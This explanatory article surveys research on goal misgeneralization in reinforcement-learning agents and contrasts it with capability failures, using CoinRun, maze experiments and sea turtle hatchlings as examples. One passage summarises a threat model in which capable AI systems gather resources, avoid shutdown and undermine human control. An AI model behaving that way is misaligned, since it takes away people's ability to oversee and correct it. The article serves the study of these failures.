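# When learned heuristics misfire: incompetent failure and competent pursuit of the wrong goal

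## Learned rules and two ways they can go wrong

AI systems that act, such as game players, robots and software agents, learn how to behave from a limited range of training situations. They often learn a rule that happens to work in those situations but misfires in others. This can happen in two ways. In a capability failure, the system no longer acts effectively and may get stuck, wander or crash. In goal misgeneralization, the system stays competent but brings about an outcome its designers did not intend. AI safety researchers distinguish the two because they pose different hazards, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

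Much of the experimental work uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. An agent acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, that scores its results. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. This produces a policy, a function that maps what the agent observes to what it does next. In a video game, the observation is the picture on the screen and the output is a move. The designers choose a reward to stand for their intended goal, but training only strengthens whatever responses earned reward and does not put the goal itself into the policy.

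In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and still made their way skilfully to the end of the level.

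The change in the coin's position is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent met in training and those it meets later. The later situations are called out-of-distribution. Reaching the right-hand end is a proxy for getting the coin. The coin was at the right-hand end on every training level, so both goals earned the same reward until the coin moved. "Get to the right-hand end" is also the agent's behavioural objective, meaning the goal that best describes what the policy does. The term does not imply that anything inside the network represents the right-hand end as a target. If the agents had instead died at the first obstacle after the same shift, that would have been a capability failure.

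### Rules of thumb and the places they fit

Psychologists studied rules of this sort in people and animals long before CoinRun agents existed. Gerd Gigerenzer, of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, has built a research programme on heuristics, which are simple rules that ignore most of the available information and still lead to good decisions. *Heuristics* (Neth and Gigerenzer, 2015) divides these rules into three components. A search rule specifies which cues to look at and in what order, a stopping rule ends the search, and a decision rule turns the findings into a choice. For example, the "take-the-best" heuristic judges which of two things is larger by going through the cues from most to least reliable, stopping at the first cue on which the two differ, and choosing whichever one that cue favours.

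An older tradition, going back to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, treats heuristics mainly as a source of systematic error. Neth and Gigerenzer reply that the error depends on the environment. Asked whether Detroit or Milwaukee has more inhabitants, about 60% of respondents in the United States correctly chose Detroit, compared with 80–90% of British and German respondents. Many of the Europeans had heard only of Detroit, and they picked the name they recognised. Recognition works as a proxy for size here because bigger cities tend to be better known. Someone who relied on it where fame and size are barely related would answer just as quickly but do much worse.

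Gigerenzer calls the fit between a heuristic and its environment ecological rationality. According to Neth and Gigerenzer, it requires a rule that matches the structure of the task and a user who has the basic capacities the rule draws on.

Catching a ball illustrates both conditions. A fielder could in principle estimate the ball's launch angle, speed and air resistance, compute the landing point and run there. *Embodied Heuristics* (Gigerenzer, 2021) describes a method that needs much less computation, the gaze heuristic. Once the ball is high in the air, the player fixes their eyes on it, starts to run, and adjusts their speed so that the angle between the line of sight and the ground stays constant. The player uses only one cue, the angle of gaze, to decide whether to speed up or slow down.

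The tangent of the angle equals the ball's height above the player's eye divided by its horizontal distance from the player. If the angle stays constant, the distance shrinks in proportion to the height, and both reach zero at the same moment, when the player catches the ball. The player doesn't need to know where the ball will land. Experiments support this. Skilled fielders catch on the run, sometimes follow a slight arc, and are poor at pointing to the landing spot. But the question is still open. *Computational elements of natural vision* (2025) lists several competing rules for the same task and describes a model that treats catching as optimal feedback control, a continual calculation of the best correction under uncertainty.

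The rule doesn't work while the ball is still climbing, because a player who kept the angle constant would have to back away from the ball. Gigerenzer's rule for that phase is to run so that the ball's image rises at a steady rate. The ball will land behind the player if the image speeds up and in front if it slows down. The method can also fail when the user lacks the capacity to carry it out. Hawks use a version of the gaze heuristic to chase flying prey, but a hawk that holds the angle correctly will still miss a bird that can change course more often per second than the hawk can.

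The theory evaluates a heuristic by how well it attains a given goal in a given environment, so it doesn't distinguish between ways of failing. For example, a fielder who freezes and one who sprints backwards get the same score because both miss the ball.

### Hatchlings that crawl inland and hatchlings that circle

Sea turtle biologists do record how hatchlings fail. Hatchlings usually emerge at night and have to reach the sea before they dry out or something eats them. They instinctively tend to move in the brightest direction. Witherington, Martin and Trindell (2014) report in *Understanding, Assessing, and Resolving Light-Pollution Problems on Sea Turtle Nesting Beaches* that a hatchling takes in light over a wide, flat field and crawls toward the brightest part. The field is about 180 degrees across and, in loggerhead turtles, extends from 10 degrees below the horizon to 30 degrees above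 it. A hatchling also turns away from tall dark shapes. On an unlit beach, both cues usually lead to the water because the open sky over the sea is bright and the dunes are dark.

Moonlight rarely upsets this, because the moon also brightens the sky, water and sand, so no one direction dominates. A lamp is far weaker than the moon but much closer. It looks very bright but lights up little else, so its direction overwhelms all the others.

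Some hatchlings head steadily away from the direct path to the sea, at times as whole groups, and leave fairly straight tracks to the lamp. Biologists call these hatchlings misoriented. Others, which they call disoriented, keep changing direction and circle. *The Effect of Artificial Light on Orientation of Hatchling Loggerhead Sea Turtles* (Wooley, Keiner and colleagues, 2024) defines the two words in much the same way. Artificial light changes where hatchlings end up, but Witherington and colleagues note that it mostly doesn't change how soon, how often or how vigorously they crawl.

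Misorientation is a close counterpart of goal misgeneralization. The hatchling's behavioural objective is something like "reach the brightest place", which on dark beaches was a good proxy for reaching the sea (natural selection is the designer here). Disorientation is a looser counterpart of capability failure, because a circling hatchling still crawls well and has lost only the ability to hold a course. Hatchlings also circle when experimenters blindfold them or put them in complete darkness. So, roughly, hatchlings circle when the cue is missing and crawl straight to the wrong place when it is misleading.

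The two failures also overlap. Misoriented hatchlings often start circling when they reach the lamp, so one animal with one rule can show both failures in a single night. In an experiment that Witherington and colleagues recount, hatchlings had black and white stripes, which they normally avoid, on one side and a plain lit surface on the other. When the striped side was twice as bright as the plain one, they still moved away from the stripes. At three times the brightness, their movement had no overall direction, and at five times, most of them headed for the stripes. These results describe groups, so "no overall direction" may mean that individuals split between the two sides, not that each one circled. Still, the experiment suggests that the kind of failure can depend on how strong the misleading cue is relative to the others.

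Florida's official reports don't show how often each kind occurs on real beaches, because they record both as disorientation. Using such reports, McNally, Oakley and colleagues (2026), in *Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County*, counted 1,048 nests from which hatchlings emerged between 2018 and 2023. Hatchlings went astray at 377 of them, or 36%, compared with a statewide average of 3% that the paper cites for 2018. About 39% of the stray hatchlings reached the water anyway, and researchers generally presume that the others died. The 39% is probably an undercount, since tides and foot traffic erase tracks.

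Donahou (2014), in *Loggerhead Sea Turtle (Caretta caretta) Hatchling Disorientation in Broward County, Florida*, came closer to separating the two by scoring over 1,200 reports for severity. Nests where all the hatchlings crawled away from the water, mostly cases of misorientation, got the top score. Nests with mixed tracks, which Donahou classes as disorientation, got a middle score. A circling hatchling may reach the sea by chance, but Donahou assumes the ranking and doesn't test it against deaths, and Witherington and colleagues describe the consequences of both as grim. The Florida Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission's *Artificial Lighting and Sea Turtle Hatchling Behavior* puts deaths from artificial light, both kinds together, at thousands of hatchlings a year in Florida.

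### Two arguments about what to expect from AI

Some people find the brittleness of learned rules reassuring. They argue that a trained policy is a bundle of local rules, each fitted to some part of the training environment, and that the policy loses its skill outside that environment. On this view, a system without skill does little harm, so a policy that fails after the environment shifts will mostly fail harmlessly.

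Neth and Gigerenzer hold a view of people similar to the opening premise. They picture the mind as an "adaptive toolbox" of separate heuristics, with no single method for every problem. The closest view about AI comes from a 2023 essay by the machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein. The essay observes that when large language models behave unexpectedly, they do something ill-conceived that depends on small details of the prompt or on the random seed, and are almost never pursuing a clear goal in place of their instructions. From this, and from how inconsistent people are, Sohl-Dickstein hypothesised that more intelligent agents behave less coherently, then tested the idea with a small pilot survey. Some scientists ranked animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. Within each category, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as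 less coherent. A loose bundle of rules would produce erratic behaviour, but so would other things, and Sohl-Dickstein doesn't claim that policies consist of local rules.

The premise that such rules lose their skill elsewhere also has support from people who are not optimists. Langosco and colleagues accept it for narrow training, where reinforcement learning without enough variety tends to memorise simple sequences of actions that stop working after a shift. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe the abilities of leading general-purpose systems as "jagged", with failures on some tasks that look easier than the ones they master. This is consistent with the premise but doesn't establish it, since uneven ability across tasks isn't the same as losing skill after a shift. The hatchlings are evidence against any general version of the premise. Their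 rule uses very few cues and evolved on dark beaches, yet many of them crawl just as steadily near a lamp.

Langosco and colleagues write that capability failures risk only "accidents due to incompetence". Sohl-Dickstein compares the risks from incoherent systems to industrial accidents and misinformation, and adds that incoherence is less likely to take anyone by surprise because it would be obvious at every stage of development. Both sources claim that an incompetent system is less dangerous than a competent one with the wrong goal, but neither says that the accidents would be small. The optimistic argument requires a stronger claim than this comparison.

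The pessimistic argument is that a model can stay skilled through many distribution shifts but often stops pursuing the intended goal. A model that skillfully pursues a proxy can do great harm, so competent failures are the main concern.

Langosco and colleagues hold all three of these premises in some form. On skill, they point out that almost every real-world problem requires a diverse training environment, and that this diversity makes abilities robust. On goals, they argue that complex environments are full of proxies, and that a proxy is often easier to learn than the intended goal, either because it relies on simpler features or because it brings reward more often along the way. Their example is human evolution, which favoured people who left descendants but produced people who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. They add that robust skill and an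 available proxy are necessary for goal misgeneralization but "by no means sufficient". Experiments are still needed to show how often a policy actually learns the proxy.

They argue that an agent with a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach "arbitrarily bad states". Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, explain why more skill could make matters worse. Suppose a policy plans ahead with two learned parts: a world model, which predicts what each action will lead to, and a reward model, which scores the predicted outcomes. A better world model should make capability failures rarer, but if the reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement lets the policy plan more competently toward the wrong outcome. The most extreme case Ngo and colleagues describe is highly capable systems that gather resources, avoid shutdown and undermine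 human control. They present this as reasoning about phenomena that nobody has yet cleanly observed.

The two arguments are more compatible than they seem. It may be true both that lost skill does little harm and that misdirected skill does a great deal. The two sides do disagree about whether skill survives a change in environment, but each may be right about different policies, with narrow training producing brittle ones and diverse training producing robust ones. They disagree most about how coherence changes as intelligence rises. Sohl-Dickstein expects it to fall, but concedes that this may not be enough for safety. The capability a system applies to a goal is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability doubles while that fraction drops from 0.8 to 0.6, the product still rises by half.

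## How to tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill

Checking either argument against a real policy requires a way to tell failures caused by a wrong goal from those caused by a lack of skill. Reward alone isn't enough, because a CoinRun agent that dies at the first obstacle and one that runs straight past the coin both get zero reward.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes the difference with a toy example. An agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, so redness is a proxy, like the right-hand end of the level in CoinRun. In mazes with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent may reliably go to either the doors or the red objects. If it goes to the red objects, its capabilities have carried over to the new mazes but its objective hasn't.

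Hubinger and colleagues worried mainly about what they call mesa-optimizers, networks that search through possible plans and compare them by an internal standard. They distinguish this standard from the network's behavioural objective, which is the reward that a perfect version of inverse reinforcement learning would identify as the best explanation of its behaviour. Later definitions did not require internal search, and Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralization can happen without it.

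In *2-D Robustness*, a short note from the same project, Mikulik (2019) replaced the usual single scale of robustness with two axes, roughly capability and alignment. More robustness is always better on a single scale but not on two axes, because people might prefer some systems to be totally confused in a new situation rather than competently pursue the wrong objective. Mikulik conceded that neither axis had an obvious measure. A reader of the note suggested measuring capability by inferring a reward function from the system's behaviour after the shift, training a fresh system to do equally well on it, and counting the training steps.

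Competent pursuit of the wrong goal had an earlier name, "objective robustness failure", which Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey used in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The 2022 papers called it "goal misgeneralization" and defined it in two different ways.

### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues took their test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which starts from an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We can predict a thing's behavior mechanically or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A falling stone is easier to predict mechanically, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the curve of its path. But a mechanical description of a network that plays Go well is a huge list of arbitrary-looking weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short and useful.

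Orseau and colleagues turned the two ways of predicting into rival statistical models. A device is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent chooses actions that serve some reward function. Let τ stand for a trajectory, the record of what a policy observed and did. Then:

P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | R) × P(R), summed over all candidate reward functions R

P(τ | device) = Σ P(τ | d) × P(d), summed over all candidate devices d

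These sums are the agent mixture and the device mixture. P(R) and P(d) are priors, the weights each candidate has before any behaviour is observed. P(τ | d) is the probability that device d would produce the trajectory. Computing P(τ | R) requires a model of how an agent with reward R behaves. In their worked example, Langosco and colleagues assume that the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and slips with probability ε, and they average over all values of ε from 0 to 1.

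By one definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the test environment is low and, on average over its trajectories τ there, P(τ | agent) is greater than P(τ | device). An agent acts to achieve an objective, while a device maps inputs to outputs without pursuing one. If reward is low and P(τ | device) is greater on average, the policy has a capability failure. For a policy with goal misgeneralization, Bayes' rule gives the likely behavioural objectives, because the probability of each objective R given τ is proportional to P(τ | R) × P(R).

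The experiment used a 20 by 20 grid and scripted paths instead of a trained policy. In training conditions, each path takes the shortest route from a random start to a fixed goal square. Paths that imitate goal misgeneralization still lead to the old square after the goal has moved. Paths that imitate a capability failure follow an imagined policy that has memorised a single route. This policy moves at random for 50 steps from a random start, but if it reaches the memorised route, it follows that route to the end. Robust paths lead to the goal wherever it is.

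| Paths | Agent mixture, −ln P | Device mixture, −ln P | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust policy | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The middle columns are negative log-likelihoods, so a lower number means a better prediction. If agents and devices start out equally probable, Bayes' rule gives the last column:

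P(agent | τ) = P(τ | agent) / [P(τ | agent) + P(τ | device)] = 1 / (1 + e^(a − d))

In the formula, a and d are the agent and device numbers from the table. For goal misgeneralization, a − d is −15.9, which makes the odds about eight million to one in favour of an agent. For the capability failure, a − d is 3, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 20.1), or about 0.047. The printed 0.0674 corresponds to a difference of about 2.63, and two numbers that far apart could easily round to 72 and 69.

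The odds are much closer for the capability failure, at roughly 14 to 1. Blind guessing among four moves for 50 steps would score 50 × ln 4, or 69.3, so the device mixture predicted these paths about as well as guessing. "Device" means only that no goal helps with prediction, not that anyone has found the mechanism. The experiment shows that the arithmetic sorts cases that were clear by construction, but a trained network's behaviour may be much less clear.

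### Ability as a further condition

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition meant to cover any learning system, not only those that learn from reward. Under this definition, a model is capable of a task in a given setting if it can do the task well there after a little tuning, relative to learning the task from scratch. The tuning could be a better prompt or brief further training. The model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the matching task well without any tuning.

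On this account, goal misgeneralization occurs when a model can achieve the intended goal in the test setting, but its behavior fits a different goal instead.

Langosco and colleagues' definition doesn't require that the system could have achieved the intended goal. Shah and colleagues added this condition because they would call it a capability failure if a system skilfully pursued the wrong goal but couldn't have achieved the intended one. They describe their account of capability as provisional, and they don't say how quick "quickly" has to be.

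### Four awkward cases

A CoinRun agent might be unable to recognise the coin anywhere except at the end of a level, a possibility Langosco and colleagues raise themselves. Under their definition, the agent would still have misgeneralized its goal, because its reward is low and attributing a goal to it predicts the run to the right better than attributing a reflex does. For Shah and colleagues, the answer depends on what happens after brief retraining. If a few levels with moved coins are enough to get the agent to collect them, it already had the ability. If it has to learn to see coins from scratch, it has a capability failure, even though its behaviour before retraining would look the same. This distinction is more useful to someone choosing a remedy, but drawing it takes an experiment.

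A thermostat is harder to classify. Orseau and colleagues, following Dennett, put it on a "knife edge", because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. If someone puts a warm lamp beside the sensor, the heating stays off and the room gets cold. This looks like skilful pursuit of a proxy, the temperature at the sensor, but the two mixtures would score nearly the same, and a small change in the priors could change the verdict. Under the definition of Shah and colleagues, the answer depends on whether moving the sensor counts as tuning. The distinction matters little for a thermostat, but it would matter more for a large policy built out of many such reflexes.

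A policy that always presses "right" is surely a device rather than an agent, but on an easy CoinRun level it looks like an agent trying to reach the right-hand end. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a similar policy in *CoinRun*, a company paper that promotes the company's own proprietary remedy. Their blind baseline switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. With coins in random places, it picked up the coin on 55.50% of levels, compared with 59.13% for a normally trained agent, so coin counts barely distinguish a skilled agent from a blind policy.

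Obstacles better distinguish an agent trying to reach the right-hand end from the blind policy. The agent will avoid a monster or take a detour where the blind policy dies or gets stuck. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent's extra 3.63 percentage points come from this kind of skill. Once the blind policy is stuck, it should count as a capability failure under both 2022 definitions, because a trivial reflex predicts everything it does and teaching it to fetch coins would mean starting from scratch.

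Finally, an agent may pursue a wrong goal badly. One path that Orseau and colleagues tested takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. Under their model, which allows for slips, an agent still explains the path better than simple reflexes do, by 72.0 to 83.5, because reflexes would be unlikely to end up at a balloon that is so hard to reach. With more wandering, this advantage would shrink and eventually reverse, with no natural cutoff between the two explanations.

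Other definitions are stricter. When choosing examples, Shah and colleagues looked for a non-trivial task on which the model scores close to the optimum. Armstrong and colleagues require the policy to behave approximately like one that maximises the wrong reward. An agent that pursues the wrong goal badly meets neither standard, so under these definitions it fails at the intended goal but doesn't count as pursuing another. A strict standard makes sense for picking convincing demonstrations, but it's riskier for a safety check because more training may make such an agent competent at pursuing the wrong goal.

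### Any behaviour fits some goal

Hubinger and colleagues concede that arguably every system has a behavioural objective, "including bricks and bottle caps". One can always define a reward that gives 1 for whatever the system does and 0 for anything else. Under such a reward, even a policy that walks into a wall is optimal, so no behaviour counts as a capability failure.

The usual reply is to limit which goals count. Shah and colleagues do this by requiring a non-trivial task. The agents-and-devices test does it through the prior, which gives very little weight to a goal made to fit one trajectory because it is one of a vast number of possible goals. On the grid, Langosco and colleagues gave equal weight to every accessible square, at most 400 of them, plus the moving goal. Adding goals that don't fit the path dilutes the agent mixture in proportion, so the list would have to be about eight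 million times longer to overturn the finding of goal misgeneralization. That margin is comfortable on a grid, but it wouldn't be if the list held every reward function one could define on the screen of a video game. Langosco and colleagues admit that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define.

The choice of prior can reverse the verdict on whether a system is an agent or a device. In one trial by Orseau and colleagues, the system heads for one balloon and then turns towards another. If agents must keep a single goal throughout, the agent mixture scores 92.1 and the device mixture 64.5 (lower is better), which gives odds of about a trillion to one for a device. If agents can occasionally change goals, the agent score for the same path drops to 30.3, and the odds become roughly 700 trillion to one for an agent.

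In another trial, the system follows the walls. Orseau and colleagues found that a simple turning rule predicts this behavior far better than their agent model does, by 20.1 to 45.6. However, the only goals in the agent model were the four balloons, so the trial could not have detected a goal of avoiding walls.

Readers of *2-D Robustness* made a related objection. A robot that plans badly for the right reward can behave just like one that plans perfectly for some odd reward, so there may be no principled way to divide its behaviour into skill and goal. One reply was that people can usually get more evidence by fine-tuning the system or prompting it differently and seeing what changes, which is also how Shah and colleagues test for capability. This makes the objection much less troublesome in practice, though it doesn't refute it.

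Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measure only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. One of their reasons is that goals have no fixed level of detail. For example, a mouse in a maze could be said to want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger.

The same vagueness affects CoinRun, where "move right" and "reach the end wall" both fit most of what the agent does. This matters less for sorting failures than for predicting what the agent will do in the next new environment, where the two goals may lead to different behavior. When sorting failures, one can conclude that the agent isn't pursuing the coin without choosing between the other two goals, because the agent mixture adds up the probabilities of all the candidate goals.

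### Scores in place of verdicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures the degree of goal-directedness, whereas the earlier tests give a yes or no. Its measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), starts from a utility function U, which assigns a value to each outcome. For each level of success at U, it considers the most random policy that achieves that level. MEG is the predictive score of the one that best predicts the actual behaviour, minus the score of guessing at random. For a single decision, each of these policies chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β sets how strongly the policy favours better actions.

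For example, suppose a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. U is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting β is ln 2, which predicts this 80% rate. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, while giving each direction a probability of ½ yields ln ½ = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

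This lets researchers score one policy against both the intended goal and a suspected proxy. After a shift, an agent that has lost its skill should score low on both, while one that skilfully pursues the proxy should score high on the proxy. However, a policy that reliably avoids the cheese scores as high as one that reliably finds it, so researchers must also check whether the policy seeks or avoids its target. MEG also compares behaviour with random choice rather than with simple mechanisms, so a policy that always presses "right" could score high for reaching the right-hand end of an empty level.

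MEG handles the bottle cap example by letting the user exclude the system's own actions from the utility function U. If U could depend on those actions, every deterministic policy could get the maximum score. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues see little value in measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it produces.

MEG is a bigger problem for diagnosing failures after a shift because it describes behaviour in one set of situations. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move takes them to different places. They leave it to future work to separate true goals, which predict behaviour across shifts, from spurious ones that happen to fit in one setting. They experimented on a grid of only 4 by 10 squares and expect that the calculation may be intractable in much larger settings.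 Rajcic and Søgaard argue that it becomes intractable as soon as agents influence one another, even with just two mice seeking the same cheese.

A model that does badly on a task may be unable to do it or may not be using the abilities it has. Everitt and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to tell these apart in language models. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe it, the method estimates a model's capabilities in controlled environments, computes the best behaviour those capabilities would allow, and uses this to judge the model's tendency to apply them to a task. This comes close to measuring the ability condition of Shah and colleagues. But a model that falls short of that best behaviour may be pursuing another goal or none, so a full diagnosis would still need something like MEG to identify the proxy.

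### When training leaves the goal open

These tests all apply to a policy that already exists. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a result about what training can rule out in advance. The paper is mainly about how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly. In one example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and a model learns from these labels, which are all accurate. "Say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" are equally good policies in training. They give different answers only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to spot.

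Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous between the training objective U and another objective V if exactly the same policies are optimal for both under all the training conditions. V diverges substantially from U if, under some other conditions, every policy that is optimal for V does very badly on U. If the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent V, a training method that could produce any agent that is optimal in training could produce one that misgeneralizes its goal.

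The proof uses an agent that acts optimally for V under all conditions. In training, the ambiguity makes it optimal for U as well, so the method may produce it. When the objectives diverge, it still pursues V with full skill and does very badly on U. CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end is close to a textbook case. More accurate rewards wouldn't help, since every reward was already correct.

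The result depends largely on the premise that the method may produce any agent that performs perfectly in training. Shah and colleagues note that which solution emerges depends on the model's inductive biases, its built-in leanings toward some solutions over others, and on chance, such as the random initial values of its parameters. The result would not apply to a method biased strongly enough toward intended goals. Training on levels where the coin moves would remove the ambiguity between the coin and the right-hand end, though the environment might still be ambiguous between the coin and something nobody has thought of. The theorem therefore shows that training can produce a skilled agent with the wrong goal, but not how likely this is. Because the agent in the proof is perfectly skilled everywhere, the theorem also doesn't show how often skill fails first.

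## What the game-playing agents did

Experiments with video games gave the first clear cases of trained agents that stayed skilful while pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues used games from Procgen, a suite of simple arcade games in which software generates a new layout for every level. An agent can't do well by memorising one route, so it has to learn to handle obstacles in general. Without that general skill, it would fail before anyone could see which goal it had learned.

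Each agent was a neural network that received the current screen image and had no memory of earlier ones. It usually trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. The researchers then tested it on altered levels without further training. They repeated the training with ten random seeds (different random starting points), and the behaviour was consistent across all ten.

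### CoinRun with the coin moved

In CoinRun, an agent earns 10 points for collecting the coin, which ends the level, and nothing for anything else. It dies if it hits an enemy or an obstacle. Each level has a wall at the far right, where the coin always was during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the wall.

Once the agents reached the end of the level, they had nothing useful left to do. *coinrun videos*, a page of randomly selected recordings from a replication by Shah and colleagues, shows agents that dodge monsters, reach the end and get no reward before time runs out. Armstrong and colleagues show an agent that keeps jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Its behavior looks rather like that of the hatchlings that crawl straight to a lamp and then circle.

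An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it often, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would collect an invisible coin by accident and used this as a baseline. They recorded a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end of the level, and goal misgeneralization if it missed the coin and reached the end. They counted capability failures on levels like those in training and goal misgeneralization on the altered levels, so the two rates aren't shares of one total. They conclude that goal misgeneralization can be a significant problem even when capability failures are rare.

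The agents skipped the coin less often than expected from the invisible-coin baseline, so seeing it did affect them somewhat. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, though, agents earned nearly the same reward over 1,000 episodes whether or not the coin was visible. That experiment used a different training algorithm and a network with memory, so the two groups of agents may really have differed in how they responded to the coin.

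Langosco and colleagues also found that training agents with the coin in a random place on just 2% of levels, or about 2,000 in 100,000, greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. Larger shares reduced it further. An earlier version of their graph of these results appeared in an online post by jbkjr and Langosco (2021), *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*. One reader estimated from that graph that the 2% share had cut the failure to about a third.

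The same reader noticed that agents died or stalled more often as random coins became more common. The reader guessed that a few random coins may teach an agent that the task involves more than running right, without making it good at the harder task. If so, partly correcting the wrong goal can introduce some capability failures.

Shah and colleagues' definition requires that the original agents could have fetched a moved coin. The 2% result doesn't show whether they could, since the improved agents had seen moved coins in training. jbkjr and Langosco looked for signs of this ability inside the network but called their results inconclusive. On ordinary levels, one internal feature seemed to detect coins. On levels with moved coins, several features responded to coins, but some also responded to buzzsaws or coloured ground, and none picked out coins regardless of their surroundings.

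Armstrong and colleagues offer more direct evidence. After ordinary training, their software produced two possible goals, and a person could pick the right one by choosing between two pictures. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on levels where the coin had been moved, using the software's estimate of the reward. Afterward it collected the coin on 71.70% of new levels, compared with about 59% for the standard agent. The extra training was one two-thousandth of the usual 200 million steps, so the agent probably had much of the ability already. However, this is a company's account of its own product, and the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins.

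CoinRun agents can also fail because they can no longer play competently. In slides presenting their paper, Langosco and colleagues illustrate this capability failure with an agent whose image of the game they had corrupted by changing the contrast. That change alters how the platforms and monsters look, whereas moving the coin leaves them looking as they did in training, so the agent can still get past them.

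### Through the wall

The agents might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, or they might have been just moving right. On ordinary levels, both goals lead to the same behaviour because the wall stops the agent.

To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues used the agents' training method, called actor-critic, which trains two linked parts. The actor is the policy and chooses the moves. The critic estimates from the current picture how much reward is still to come. Training strengthens moves that turn out better than the critic estimated and weakens those that turn out worse, so the critic shapes the actor without choosing any moves itself.

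The researchers first tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. Its value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference. This is understandable, since every reward in training had come at the end of a level.

The researchers then changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. An agent seeking the place its critic rated highest would have stopped at the wall, or gone back after passing through. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked around the 35th time step, when the agent was just to the left of the wall. But the agent reached the wall 114 times and walked on through it every time.

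Training had given the actor no incentive to stop at the wall. The level ended as soon as the agent reached the coin, so a policy that would have stopped at the wall earned the same reward as one that would have carried on. The critic and the actor had each learned a different thing that went together with the coin. Langosco and colleagues describe the actor's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

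"Go right" therefore describes the policy's behavioural objective better than "get to the right-hand end", which fits only while a solid wall blocks the way. It is an odd goal because, unlike reaching a wall, the agent can never complete it. In this respect, the trained agent is closer to the blind policy that always moves right than its behaviour on ordinary levels suggests, though it moves right with real skill.

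The test also matters to anyone trying to infer an agent's goal from its value estimates. Someone who examined only the critic would have predicted that the agent would stay at the wall, and would have been wrong all 114 times. Langosco and colleagues add that an actor could pursue a wrong goal even if its critic had learned to value the right things.

### A corner, a colour and a surplus of keys

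Two more experiments used mazes in which the agent, drawn as a mouse, has to find its reward. In Procgen's original maze game, a piece of cheese lies in a random spot. Langosco and colleagues changed the training mazes so that the cheese was always in the upper right corner, then tested the agent with the cheese in random places. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. The walls differed from maze to maze, so it had to navigate each maze to get there.

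They also trained a series of agents with the cheese placed randomly in a square region around the corner, using a larger region for each agent. Larger regions improved performance on mazes with the cheese anywhere, but the researchers were somewhat surprised that agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, by contrast, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels made a big difference. One likely reason is that those coins could be anywhere in a level, while an agent that heads for the corner is still rewarded when the cheese is nearby. Researchers later studied the internal workings of a maze agent's network. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) used a similar maze to compare ways of choosing training levels.

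In both CoinRun and the corner maze, the agent favoured a position or direction over a visible object. The next experiment removed position as a cue by placing the reward, a yellow diagonal line, in a random spot during training. Each test maze replaced this line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent could match either the colour or the shape of its old target. It went to the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner.

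The agent misgeneralized its goal if the designers wanted it to collect lines, but not if they wanted it to collect yellow things. The training reward fit both goals equally well, so the 89% reflects the inductive biases of the network and its training, which in this case favoured colour.

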